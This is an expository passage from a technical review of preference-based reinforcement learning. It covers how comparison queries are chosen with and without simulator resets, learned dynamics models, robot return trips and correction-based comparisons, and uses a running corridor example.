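Because people may judge by regret, some recent methods learn an advantage function or a policy directly from clips. One of them, contrastive preference learning, learns a policy without a reward model. As Rajaram and colleagues describe it, the method scores a clip by the discounted sum of log π(a | s), the log probability that the policy gives to each action in the clip. Training adjusts the policy so that preferred clips score higher than rejected ones, using ordinary supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning.

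This score accounts for the starting state automatically. The probabilities of the actions in any state add up to 1, so a good position can't raise a clip's score unless the policy also gives high probability to the actions the agent takes there. Suppose a policy for the corridor moves right with probability 0.88 and left with probability 0.12 on every square. The logarithms of these probabilities differ by 2, the same as the difference in regret between a step right and a step left. Without discounting, clip B therefore beats clip A by 6 points, as it does under regret, and the method never has to estimate V*.

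In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) learn an advantage function explicitly. They follow Knox and colleagues in assuming that people compare sums of advantages, and they fit a neural network with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. They are concerned that many different sets of step scores have the same sum. In the detour 8-7-8-9-10, the first step accounts for the entire regret of 2, but a network could fit whole-clip comparisons equally well by assigning a regret of 0.5 to each of the four steps. Most methods then use these unreliable individual scores to train the policy.

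PAWS uses only the total. It trains the policy to imitate recorded clips and gives every action in a clip the same weight,

w = exp(A / λ),

where A is the clip's summed advantage. The number λ determines how selective the training is. If it is too high, the agent imitates good and bad clips almost equally, and if it is too low, only a few clips count. PAWS sets it automatically, based on how many clips should effectively contribute.

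With λ = 2, clip B would get about 20 times the weight of clip A, so the agent would mostly learn to move right. If the weights used return plus end value instead, clip A would get 1.6 times the weight of clip B because it started next to the exit, and the agent would learn to walk away from the exit as clip A does. A method that imitates whole clips with different starting places therefore must account for the starting state.

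PAWS consistently outperformed established methods in simulated manipulation and locomotion tasks. Taranovic and colleagues got their labels from a program with access to measures such as the true reward or action values, rather than from people, so the results support training on whole clips but don't show whether people judge by regret.

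## How are queries chosen with and without resets?

A person can answer only a limited number of queries, so it matters which pairs they see. With arbitrary resets, a program can construct a query by choosing a starting state and two behaviours that its candidate reward functions rank differently, then running both. Without arbitrary resets, it has to select two clips from the agent's recorded behaviour. 1,000 clips form 499,500 pairs, but these cover only the places where the agent has been. If every run in the corridor starts on square 7 and goes straight to the exit, no pair contains square 2, so no selection rule can reveal what a person thinks of it.

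### Constructing a pair from scratch

Wilson and colleagues drew starting states and policies at random and kept the promising combinations. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) instead used optimisation to build queries that would help them learn how people would like an autonomous car to drive. Sadigh (2017) explains in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* that rating one manoeuvre for safety from 1 to 10 is hard, so people choose the safer of two manoeuvres.

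The reward is a weighted sum of features of the whole trajectory, w·φ(ξ), and the program keeps a probability for every possible set of weights w. After an answer, it multiplies the probability of each w by the chance that a person with those weights would have answered that way. The total then drops below 1, and the amount lost is the volume removed. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, write the choice of query as

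max over x₀, u_R, u_A, u_B of min{ E[1 − P(A preferred | w)], E[1 − P(B preferred | w)] },

where both averages are over the current belief about w. The starting state is x₀, the actions of the other cars are u_R, and u_A and u_B are two sequences of actions for the car that the person judges. Both trajectories share x₀ and u_R, so the traffic repeats itself exactly and only the car's own driving differs. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) uses the same kind of query, with two alternative trajectories from one initial state.

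The minimum in the formula guards against an uninformative answer. Suppose four sets of weights are equally likely and three predict with certainty that the person picks A. If the person picks A, the answer removes only a quarter of the volume. A pair that splits the four sets evenly removes half the volume whichever answer the person gives.

In a driving simulator, Sadigh and colleagues' method learned the reward faster than methods that ignored earlier answers when choosing queries or did not construct their own queries. But every query required a new optimisation while the person waited. Bıyık and Sadigh therefore sampled 500,000 pairs in advance and chose ten queries at a time. Their most elaborate procedure takes the 200 highest-scoring pairs, finds the two that are most alike, discards the less informative one, and repeats this until ten remain. This method also selects from a pool,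 but the program can fill the pool with pairs that start from any states the designers choose.

### When the best-scoring question is useless

The volume formula has a flaw, which Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, exposed with a short proof. The two averages add up to 1, so the smaller one can't exceed 1/2. Two identical trajectories reach this maximum, because each answer has probability 1/2 under every w and therefore removes half the volume. But it removes the same share from every w, so once the program rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, its belief is exactly what it was before. Bıyık and colleagues conclude that volume removal worked in practice because the optimiser tended to stop at some other, locally best pair. (Wilson and colleagues' Expected Belief Change doesn't have this flaw, since it compares beliefs after rescaling.)

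Volume removal may also choose two trajectories that are too similar for a person to compare. Suppose a household robot is learning how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate. Every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the person's favourite, and the person prefers whichever option is closer to it. Volume removal may then offer a choice between 4.9 and 5.1, which divides the range in half, but nobody can see the difference. A choice between 2 and 8 would also divide the range in half, and most people could answer it.

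Bıyık and colleagues replace volume with information gain:

gain = H(answer) − E[ H(answer | w) ].

H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, which is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is the uncertainty in the program's prediction of the answer. The second is how unsure the person would be, averaged over the possible weights. A good query has a large first term and a small second one. The table compares the two criteria for pairs on which half of the candidate weights may predict a different answer from the other half.

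| Pair | Chance of picking A under each half of the weights | Volume score | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical trajectories | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| Noticeable difference | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.47 bits |
| Unmistakable difference | 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 1 bit |

Information gain can also determine when to stop asking queries. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty, such as the time a query takes to answer, from each query's information gain, and end the session when every remaining query has a negative total.

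*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compares the two criteria in simulation and with people, who each answered 15 queries of each kind. Information gain led to faster learning and fewer wrong answers, especially among the early queries.

The criterion doesn't require trajectories to share a start, since Bıyık and colleagues describe each one by its own initial state and actions. However, it counts a question as easy if the model predicts a large difference in score. Comparing a clip of a robot lying on its back with one of a robot in full stride might therefore count as very easy, even if a person is unsure whether to judge the movement or the position.

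Choosing states freely can also make questions harder to answer. Cui and Niekum object to methods that ask a person for the best action in a single state, because people are not used to choosing actions out of context. They propose queries based on trajectories instead.

### Designing the environment as well

Comparing routes on a map can't show how much a person minds gravel if none of the routes crosses it. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) therefore changes the environment before generating trajectories. It can change the wind in a lunar landing game, the positions of objects on a table, or the surfaces of the roads a delivery robot might take. This is more control than an arbitrary reset provides, because changing the wind also changes which state follows which.

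For a given environment, an inner search samples many sets of weights from the program's current belief, keeps a few that differ strongly, and computes the best trajectory for each. It then calculates the information gain of every pair of these trajectories and keeps the pair with the highest gain. An outer search uses the results from the environments tried so far to pick the next one. Both trajectories in a query belong to the same environment, and in the delivery task every route also has the same start and goal.

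With ten simulated users per task, the correlation between the learned and true rewards reached 0.998 in the landing game, 0.979 on the table and 0.906 in the delivery task. A baseline loosely based on the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues levelled off at about 0.6 and stopped finding informative queries after about eight. It followed the best policy for its average estimate of the weights, with some random exploration, and couldn't change the environment. It used a single belief about linear weights, whereas the original method used an ensemble of neural networks.

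Tung and colleagues also had 25 people try CRED, this baseline and a third method that showed random trajectories in randomly varied environments. Participants answered six queries per task, and the table gives the medians.

| Measure | CRED | Random trajectories and environments | Average-estimate baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with true reward, table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with true reward, delivery | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
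| Ease of choosing (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

CRED's advantage in correlation was statistically significant except against the random method in the tabletop task. The researchers had told participants to prefer routes that avoid asphalt and arm movements that avoid electronics. The study therefore shows how well six answers convey a known preference, which is easier than finding out what someone wants.

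The random method did much better with simulated users. In the delivery task, CRED did not outperform it in simulation, partly because the random method's trajectories didn't have to reach the goal and so covered a wider range of features. People found these trajectories harder to interpret, but that difficulty doesn't affect simulated users' answers.

### Selecting from recorded clips

Christiano and colleagues could not construct pairs in this way, so they chose the pairs of recorded clips on which their ensemble of three reward models disagreed most. The program draws ten times as many pairs as it needs. For each pair, each model adds up its predicted rewards for each clip and converts the difference between the totals into a probability that the person picks the first clip. The program then sends the person the pairs whose three probabilities have the highest variance.

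Here are four possible pairs. The last column gives the entropy of the average prediction, which some later methods use instead of the variance.

| What the three models predict | Score differences | Probabilities of picking clip 1 | Variance | Entropy of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same clear winner | 2, 2, 2 | 0.88, 0.88, 0.88 | 0 | 0.53 bits |
| The same winner by different margins | 2, 4, 6 | 0.88, 0.98, 1.00 | 0.003 | 0.27 bits |
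| Different winners | 2, 0, −2 | 0.88, 0.50, 0.12 | 0.097 | 1 bit |
| A toss-up | 0, 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 1 bit |

Disagreement, measured as the variance across the models' predictions, selects pairs on which the models predict different winners. Entropy doesn't distinguish these from pairs that every model predicts are close to 50/50. If the clips in a 50/50 pair really are equally good, the answer to the query will be mostly random. Variance has the advantage of ignoring such pairs, as does information gain.

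Even so, when Christiano and colleagues retrained their agents with randomly chosen queries, they found that choosing by disagreement had made performance worse on some tasks. They call the disagreement rule a crude approximation and would have preferred to estimate the expected value of each answer. They show the results only as learning curves, averaged over five runs for the robots and three for the Atari games, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

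### Why disagreement can waste queries

One possible cause is that the models disagree in ways that don't affect the agent's behaviour. Suppose three reward models all give −1 per step in squares 4 to 9 of the corridor, but give −1.5, −1 and −0.5 per step in squares 0 to 3, which the agent has rarely visited. Every step has a negative reward under all three models, so walking right is the best policy everywhere under each.

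Suppose the agent walks from square 0 to 3 in one clip and from 7 to 10 in another. The models' score differences are −1.5, 0 and 1.5, which give probabilities of 0.18, 0.50 and 0.82, with a variance of 0.067. Another pair might affect how the agent should move near the exit, but if its score differences were only 0.5, 0 and −0.5, its variance would be 0.01 and the program would choose the first pair. The answer would improve the estimate of the reward in the far squares without changing what the agent does.

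Starting both clips in the same place would have prevented this waste. If two three-step clips start from square 1 and make every move from one of squares 0 to 3, each contains the same uncertain cost three times, so it cancels out and the models' predictions agree. When the clips start in different places, any uncertainty about how those places compare adds to the variance.

The ablation used synthetic answers, so confusion over different starting states can't explain why choosing queries by disagreement did worse than choosing them at random. Redundancy is another possible cause, since the 2017 rule scores each pair separately and doesn't remove similar queries, as Bıyık and Sadigh's method does. With human raters, confusing pairs could produce wrong answers as well as wasted ones.

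Researchers could separate these causes in a simulator. They would save states from the middle of ordinary runs and use them to build two pools of clip pairs, one where both clips start from the same state and one where they start from different states. In each pool, they would compare choosing queries by disagreement with choosing them at random, using the same number of synthetic answers. If disagreement beat random choice only when the clips shared a starting state, the different starting states would be the likely problem. If disagreement did better once researchers left out clips from old policies, rarely visited states would be the better explanation. Repeating the test with people would show how much human confusion adds to the problem.

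### Asking about what the agent does now

Later methods changed both the selection rule and the pool. PEBBLE, the 2021 method that rescores stored experience whenever its reward model changes, starts with a phase in which the agent explores a wide range of behaviour without any feedback. The first queries then have more variety to draw on than the flailing of an untrained policy. Its selection rules, as Tung and colleagues describe them, include ensemble disagreement and the entropy of the predicted preference. (Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, define the entropy rule differently, as a search for clips whose states lie far apart.)

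According to Ni and colleagues, both rules beat random choice on complex tasks in the PEBBLE experiments. This result is more favourable than the one from 2017. The early exploration may partly explain the difference, but the tasks and the learning algorithm also differed.

In 2023, Hu, Li and colleagues described a problem they called query-policy misalignment. A query can be informative about the reward in general but of little use to the current policy, because it concerns behaviour the agent no longer produces. Their method, QPA, picks clips from the agent's recent experience. Ni and colleagues explain that QPA also trains the policy more often on the kind of experience the person has judged. In the corridor example, QPA would stop picking clips of squares 0 to 3 once the agent stopped going there.

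However, recent clips may all look alike, and they contain nothing from places a better policy would visit but the current one doesn't.

Ni and colleagues compared PEBBLE and QPA with their own method, SENIOR, on six simulated robot tasks. They added SENIOR to PEBBLE and to MRN, which also adjusts the reward model according to how well the agent's value estimates fit the answers. The table shows average success rates over five runs after a million steps. Each method received 1,000 answers for opening and unlocking the door and 250 for the other tasks.

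| Task | PEBBLE | QPA | SENIOR on PEBBLE | SENIOR on MRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door lock | 82% | 90% | 92% | 98% |
| Window close | 60% | 26% | 98% | 100% |
| Handle press | 42% | 80% | 94% | 100% |
| Window open | 20% | 36% | 68% | 90% |
| Door open | 60% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Door unlock | 52% | 28% | 84% | 96% |
| Average | 53% | 53% | 86% | 97% |

QPA did better than PEBBLE on three tasks, worse on two and equally well on one. Querying recent clips therefore did not reliably improve performance in this test, although the developers of a competing method ran it.

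### Selecting clips with clear movement

SENIOR's selection rule ignores the reward model. Ni and colleagues point out that a clip in which the robot hardly moves can have high uncertainty and still teach little, and that it may attract wrong answers. The program therefore samples random pairs of recorded clips and measures how closely the positions of the robot's hand cluster together in each. It keeps the pairs with the most spread-out positions, then finds the main line of movement in each clip and selects the pairs whose lines point in the most different directions. (A line can point either way, and the published formula doesn't specify how to choose, so two clips with the same movement could in principle count as opposites.)

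The clips in a pair generally start in different states. In the corridor, the rule would favour the pair from the previous section in which the agent walks from square 9 to 6 in one clip and from 2 to 5 in the other, because it moves in every step and the directions are opposite. This movement makes the difference between the clips easy to see, but partial return, return plus end value and regret each predict a different answer, so interpreting the person's answer still requires knowing which criterion they used.

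Ni and colleagues had a program answer the queries by comparing true rewards, so their results don't show whether people find the selected pairs easier. They do show that the choice of pairs matters, since changing only MRN's selection rule, from disagreement to SENIOR's, improved its results across the six tasks. In a separate test on two tasks, making 10% of the answers wrong sharply reduced success, so a rule that prevented human mistakes could help a lot.

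The full method also changes what gets recorded by giving the agent a bonus for visiting states that are common in the clips people have judged but rare in its recent experience. The bonus shrinks over time. In the door-lock task, it concentrated the agent's exploration around the lock within 200,000 steps, so later queries could show more of the relevant movements.

### Randomised exploration and experimental design

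Unlike these selection rules, the method in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) comes with a guarantee about the final policy. In each round, it draws reward weights at random, with more variation where the answers so far leave more doubt. It then trains a policy for these weights and records one trajectory from that policy and one from a reference policy. CRED also computes the best behaviour for sampled weights, but it can choose the environment in which to show it, whereas here the agent must reach any state from its usual starting states.

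The program collects many trajectory pairs before querying any of them. For each pair, it computes the difference x between the two trajectories' discounted feature totals. It summarises the chosen queries in a matrix V, which starts as a multiple of the identity matrix and gains a term xxᵀ for every query. The program then chooses the next query that most increases the determinant of V, a criterion called D-optimal design.

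With two features, suppose earlier queries have left V with 20 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its determinant is 40. A pair of trajectories that differs by 2 in only the first feature raises the determinant to 24 × 2 = 48. A pair that differs by 2 in only the second raises it to 20 × 6 = 120, so the program chooses that pair, which adds evidence about the feature with less evidence so far. A pair with identical feature totals adds nothing. The program stops adding queries once the determinant reaches the value it would have if every pair had been queried once. The person can then answer the whole batch in any order.

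The guarantee concerns the total shortfall R(T), which adds up how far the policies fall below the optimal value over T rounds. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(T) ≤ O( √( κ d³ T log³(dT/δ) ) ),

where d is the number of features and κ is large if some possible comparisons are so one-sided that their answers carry little information. The total grows roughly with the square root of T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes a linear reward, answers that follow the Bradley-Terry model, and a training algorithm that can find a nearly optimal policy for any weights. It doesn't promise fewer queries in the worst case, where any method with this rate needs a number of queries proportional to T.

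In a simulated cart-pole task with synthetic answers, the method performed about as well as training on the true reward. The version with D-optimal design needed far fewer queries than the version that queried every pair.

The method needs only episodic resets, and each trajectory's starting state is drawn independently at random from the usual ones. The two trajectories in a pair therefore start in the same state only by chance, unless the environment has a single starting state. Any effect of the starting states on the feature totals is included in x, so D-optimal design may select a pair partly because one trajectory started in a better position than the other.

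## Can a learned model or a physical return replace the reset?

Two trajectories can share a starting state even when no simulator is available. A program can learn a model that predicts the effects of the agent's actions and use it to generate both trajectories, or the agent can physically return to the starting state and run the second trajectory from there.

### Comparing plans that the agent never carries out

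A dynamics model predicts the next state from a state and an action. It can be used like a simulator and reset to any state, but its accuracy depends on the experience it was trained on. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) use a dynamics model to generate queries. Their method, MoP-RL, trains a neural network to minimize the squared difference between predicted and actual next states.

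The agent collects the data for this network before anyone answers a query. In a simple maze, it took random actions from various starting states. Random actions explore too little in harder tasks, so there the agent earned a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The bonus is the error of a second network, which learns to predict the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network. This error is large in states that the second network has rarely seen.

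The queries come from trajectories that the program predicts during planning. Before each step, the program samples many random action sequences, predicts where each would lead from the agent's current state, and scores the results with the reward model plus a novelty bonus. It keeps the best sequences, samples new ones close to them, and repeats this several times. The agent takes the first action of the final plan, and the program then plans again. At one random moment in each episode, the program saves some of the predicted trajectories. It includes poor ones from the early rounds because plans from the last round alone would look too similar. The person then compares the pairs with the highest information gain.

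All the trajectories saved in an episode begin in the agent's state at that moment, so each query is a same-start comparison and the agent doesn't have to return anywhere. In the corridor, an agent that has just reached square 5 could show a person the plans 5-6-7 and 5-4-3 without carrying out either. The starting state is also certain to be reachable, while one chosen at random might not be.

Liu and colleagues compared MoP-RL with PEBBLE, which learns without a dynamics model. Both methods received the same number of answers, all from a program that made no mistakes and skipped pairs with nearly equal rewards. The table counts complete runs in the environment and leaves out versions of MoP-RL that also used demonstrations.

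| Task and number of answers | Method | Exploration runs | Training runs | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze seen as coordinates, 60 | PEBBLE | 150 | 200 | 350 | 100% success |
| | MoP-RL | 1,000 | 30 | 1,030 | 100% success |
| Maze seen as images, 1,000 | PEBBLE | 5,000 | 3,300 | 8,300 | 0% success |
| | MoP-RL | 2,000 | 800 | 2,800 | 25% success |
| Robot scratching an itch, 80 | PEBBLE | 150 | 100 | 250 | Reward of −46.1 |
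| | MoP-RL | 2,500 | 8 | 2,508 | Reward of −26.9 |

Liu and colleagues emphasise that MoP-RL needed far fewer runs than PEBBLE once the queries began. With the exploration runs included, however, it used about three times as many runs as PEBBLE in the first maze and ten times as many in the scratching task. It used fewer runs overall only in the image maze, where Liu and colleagues had to adapt PEBBLE to images and MoP-RL succeeded in 4 of 16 test runs.

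The exploration can reduce the total number of runs if several people want the same robot to behave differently, since the dynamics model doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. In the first maze, if both methods could reuse their exploration and every user needed the same number of training runs, both methods would have used 1,150 runs after five users. From the sixth user on, MoP-RL would have used fewer runs in total.

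The experiments don't show that a dynamics model reduces human labelling, because both methods received the same number of answers. However, MoP-RL got better results in two of the tasks.

A few imperfect demonstrations helped more clearly. The program trained a policy to imitate them and ran it inside the dynamics model from a common starting state, with varying amounts of random noise. It then labelled the less noisy run in each pair as better, without involving a person. With two demonstrations, MoP-RL reached 100% success in the first maze after 18 training runs, whereas without them it was still failing every time. With ten demonstrations, success in the image maze rose from 25% to 69%.

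### Judging accidents before they happen

If a rater sees only recorded behaviour, the robot has to crash before anyone can mark down the crash. That is acceptable in a video game but not on a road. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, propose showing people behaviour that the agent has never tried. Their method, ReQueST, learns from recorded experience how likely any trajectory τ is, written p(τ). It then constructs the trajectory that maximises

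J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J measures how useful a label would be and λ sets how realistic the trajectory has to be. ReQueST uses four versions of J, each of which produces its own queries:

- Disagreement between several reward models, to find behaviour whose reward is uncertain.
- High predicted reward, to catch behaviour that the reward model wrongly considers good.
- Low predicted reward, to collect examples of danger that the agent would rarely encounter.
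- Distance from trajectories that already have labels, to add variety.

The user labels every step of a trajectory as good, unsafe or neutral. Reddy and colleagues note that pairwise comparisons could replace these labels. The program can choose the first state as well as the actions, so it could also start both trajectories in a pair from the same state.

In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal region on a square map and avoid a trap. It started in the lower left corner during training, far from the trap, but in the upper right corner during testing, close to it. Methods that collected labels only on real behaviour never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model detected every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one.

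The queries with high predicted reward also exposed a mistake in the reward model before the agent could act on it. The demonstrations led up and to the right towards the goal, so the early reward model predicted even higher reward past the goal in the same direction. ReQueST therefore generated queries in the upper right corner, and the simulated user labelled them neutral.

This test favoured ReQueST. Reddy and colleagues wrote the dynamics by hand instead of learning them, and each query was a single jump from the starting point to any place on the map, whether or not the agent could make that jump. ReQueST could therefore query any state, in effect, as with an arbitrary reset. When the final test used the same starting point as training, ReQueST did no better than learning from real trajectories, and sometimes did worse.

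The dynamics model also needs data, and collecting it can be dangerous. Reddy and colleagues collected it by taking random actions, which may cause the accidents that the method is meant to prevent. They argue that one model can be reused for many later tasks, and that safe demonstrations could replace the random actions.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested the second suggestion with real people. Twenty contractors explored a three-dimensional game world and were told to avoid its dangers. A network learned from their recordings to predict the next video frames. Contractors then watched predicted videos in 50-frame clips and drew a curve showing how good each moment was. The task was to collect apples on a platform without falling off the edge.

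The resulting agent collected two of the three apples on average, with 3 to 20 times fewer falls in training than a standard algorithm. Most of the remaining falls happened while people were exploring. Exploration took 160 hours of human time and the curves took 10, so 94% of the human time went into replacing the simulator. The learned reward also needed a hand-written bonus for eating an apple, because the curves rewarded being near one.

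### When the predicted clip is wrong

A person who compares predicted clips may be judging behavior that the real system could never produce. Suppose the dynamics model for the corridor wrongly predicts that pressing "left" on square 5 moves the agent to the right. A clip then shows the agent pressing "left" and walking to the exit, and the person prefers it to a clip of the agent wandering around.

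The harm depends on what the reward model takes as input. If it scores only the squares shown in the clip, the person's answer is still valid evidence about those squares. If it also scores the action, it may learn to reward pressing "left", which takes the real agent away from the exit. Liu and colleagues used state-only reward models for their mazes, but the reward models for the scratching task and a Hopper backflip also depend on the action.

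Longer clips make errors more likely, because each prediction starts from the one before. If every step had an independent 1% chance of a serious error, a 15-step clip would be free of serious errors 86% of the time and a 50-step clip only 61% of the time. Real errors can grow faster, since one wrong prediction may put the model in a situation its training data never covered.

Rahtz and colleagues reduced the problem by training their model to predict several steps ahead instead of one. Their agent also corrected its course during use by planning 100 steps ahead, carrying out 50, and then planning again from what it actually saw. A predicted clip shown to a rater isn't corrected in this way.

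Neither Liu and colleagues nor Reddy and colleagues report how prediction error changes with clip length. The closest measurement is a test in which Reddy and colleagues varied λ, which controls how realistic the queries must be. On the map with the trap, the agent succeeded only when λ was zero, because the useful queries were impossible moves. In a car racing game where the agent sees images, the best results came from requiring every step to follow the dynamics model's predictions. Reddy and colleagues also started each query in that game from a real recorded state, because earlier attempts had produced queries that no person could understand, even when λ was high. The labels came from simulated users, so the test measures how realism affects learning but not how often strange clips confuse people.

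Theory gives some idea of how much an inaccurate dynamics model can hurt performance. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) considers cases where the learner has only old recordings and can't experiment, such as treatment decisions in intensive care. Its method, Sim-OPRL, fits a dynamics model to the recordings and has an expert compare trajectories simulated with that model.

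For a simpler version, in which the expert compares the recordings themselves, Pace and colleagues prove that with high probability the final policy falls short of the best one by at most

H · R_max · C · √( (c / N) · log(…) ) + a term for errors in the learned reward.

Here H is the number of steps in an episode, R_max is the highest possible total reward, N is the number of recorded steps and c is a constant. C is large when the recordings contain little of what the best policy would do. If N stays the same, doubling H slightly more than doubles the first term. If the recordings also become twice as long, N doubles and the term grows by a factor of about 1.4.

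In this bound, more answers from the expert shrink only the reward term, so they can't make up for poor data about the dynamics. The bound limits how much the final policy can lose, not the error in a clip someone watches. Sim-OPRL protects the final policy by subtracting a penalty wherever the dynamics or the reward is uncertain. A clinician comparing two simulated treatments would still have to trust that the patient's predicted response was realistic.

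### Sending the robot back

A robot can avoid prediction errors by physically returning to where it started. *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (Balsells, Torne and colleagues, 2023) introduces GEAR, a system in which a robot alternates between travelling to a goal and travelling back. One policy handles both directions because it takes the destination as an input. The policy learns from the robot's own recordings by treating a state that the robot reached, even by accident, as if it had been the goal.

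People guide the exploration by looking at two states and saying which is closer to the goal, rather than by comparing trajectories. GEAR fits a distance d to their answers with the Bradley-Terry formula, using −d as the score. In the corridor, the true distance from square x to the exit is 10 − x. If d equals that distance, the formula would give a probability of 0.99 that a person picks square 7 over square 2.

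In GEAR, people judge which of two states is closer to success. This difference is the same head start that can distort a comparison of clips from squares 7 and 2. The learned distance describes how far a state is from success, so it resembles a value function with its sign reversed. These judgments suit tasks defined by a final state, but they can't express a preference about how the robot gets there.

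GEAR uses the distances to choose intermediate targets from states that the robot has already visited, favouring those closer to the goal. If squares 3 to 7 were the candidates, it would pick square 7 with probability 0.64. Before choosing, it removes any state that the robot probably can't reach from its current position, judging by how often the recordings contain a route between the two. This check matters more without episodic resets, because the robot doesn't keep going back to the same start, and a state that was easy to reach an hour ago may now be out of reach. HuGE, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, lacked this check, and in the simulated tests without resets it often chose targets that the robot couldn't reach and got stuck.

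Balsells and colleagues tried GEAR on two real robots, each starting with about ten demonstrations. A TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, learned to drive between opposite corners of a furnished room. Over eight hours, 40 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk gave 453 answers. A set of 12 questions took about two minutes, so 453 would take roughly 75 minutes of human work. An overhead camera tracked the robot's position and helped it avoid collisions.

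The other robot, a Franka arm, learned to push a bowl between two corners of a small arena in one hour, with 200 answers from 22 people. Balsells and colleagues report that both robots learned their tasks, but they show the success rates only as curves.

Both experiments came close to training without resets. The TurtleBot drove back by itself during training. The Franka arm pushed the bowl back, but about once every 30 minutes the bowl got stuck in a corner and a person had to nudge it free. The researchers also placed the bowl in a chosen corner before each test to measure success.

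In simulation, with a program answering the queries, GEAR also outperformed a version of Christiano and colleagues' 2017 method that alternated between the same two goals. In a separate simulated test with human answers, crowd workers taught the system about as well as experts did.

GEAR's return trips let the robot practise again, but they don't produce same-start comparisons because raters never see two attempts from one state. A researcher could record such attempts after each return, but the starts would match only approximately because GEAR counts any position within a set distance of the target as an arrival. Steering back also uses up experience, and theorists have worked out how much for some settings. The rollouts of Fürnkranz and colleagues require many exact returns, which would be practical only in software.

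### A correction as a comparison

A human correction can provide a comparison from a common state without any return. In *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026), an operator watches a Franka arm and takes over with a hand controller when it does something wrong. For the state where this happens, the program records the operator's action as preferred and the policy's proposed action as rejected. The arm carries out only the operator's action, so it never has to go back and try the other one. If the corridor agent were about to step left from square 5 and the operator moved it right, the program would record "on square 5, right is better than left". Fürnkranz and colleagues obtained the same kind of training example from thousands of simulated runs.

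OHP-RL doesn't learn a reward from these comparisons. An image classifier supplies a reward of 1 when the robot completes the task, and standard reinforcement learning estimates from it how valuable each action is. The comparisons add a second influence, which pulls the policy towards the operator's action and pushes it away from the rejected one. The strength of this influence in a given state is a learned number, trained towards

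β = 1 / (1 + exp(−[Q(s, operator's action) − Q(s, policy's current action)])),

where Q is the estimated value of an action. If the two actions are equally good, β is 0.5. It falls below 0.5 once the policy's own action looks better, so an old correction gradually loses influence as the robot improves.

Mo and colleagues tested the trained policies without an operator and compared them with five other ways of using corrections. The last column shows the best competing result for each task.

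| Task | OHP-RL | Best competing result |
|---|---|---|
| Press a bell | 100% | 100% |
| Push a ball | 70% | 46% |
| Move a sandbag | 68% | 66% |

The comparisons alone were not enough. When Mo and colleagues removed the part of the training that used the success reward, the robot pressed the bell correctly only 34% of the time. One likely reason is that the operator corrects only some states, and a preference between two actions in one state doesn't show which states are worth reaching.

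OHP-RL avoids arbitrary resets, but the experiments still ran in episodes, and the sandbag task began from randomised conditions. Mo and colleagues don't explain how the ball and the sandbag got back into position between attempts. Their results therefore show that a real robot can learn from same-state comparisons without returning to that state, but they don't show that it can learn without episodic resets.

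## How much more experience is needed without a simulator?

An agent without a simulator has to travel to the state where a comparison should begin, and it learns nothing about a person's preferences on the way. In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) estimate how many extra steps this takes by solving the same learning problem both with a simulator and with only episodic resets. They count environment steps and comparisons separately because a person's answer is often harder to obtain than a step.

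### From preferences to values

Their setting has S states and A actions, and every episode starts in the same state s₀ and lasts H steps. Each state belongs to one step of the episode, so in a five-step version of the corridor, square 7 with three steps left and square 7 with one step left are different states. The rewards are scaled so that values lie between 0 and 1. The algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, find a policy whose value from s₀ is within ε of the best.

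Most efficient algorithms for this kind of problem estimate the value of each action. Comparisons don't allow that, since adding a constant to every step's reward changes none of the answers. Xu and colleagues therefore rely on contests between policies. Two policies each produce a trajectory from the same state s, and the person picks one. The main assumption is that if policy π₁ has a higher value from s than policy π₂, then

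P(π₁ wins from s) − 1/2 ≥ C₀ [V^π₁(s) − V^π₂(s)],

where C₀ is a positive constant that applies to all states and policies. If C₀ is 0.5, a policy with an advantage of 0.2 in value has to win at least 60% of its contests.

The assumption can fail even when the person never makes a mistake. Xu and colleagues prove this with a two-step task in which only the first action matters:

| First action | Possible total rewards | Average |
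|---|---|---|
| A | 1 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0.01 | 0.208 |
| B | Always 0.02 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.5 with probability 0.6, otherwise 0 | 0.3 |

A person who always picks the trajectory with the higher reward prefers B to A 80% of the time, C to B 60% of the time, and A to C 52% of the time. Each action loses to one of the others, so there is no overall winner. B has by far the lowest average reward, but it usually beats A because it is slightly better than A's most common outcome.

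The person's mistakes help here, as in the earlier gambling example. If the person follows the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, large differences in reward affect the answers more than small ones. C then beats A 52% of the time and B 57%, and A beats B 54%, which gives the same order as the averages. Xu and colleagues prove that their assumption holds if the probability of preferring a trajectory rises linearly with its advantage in reward. It also holds if nothing in the environment is random and the person picks the better trajectory with a fixed probability above one half.

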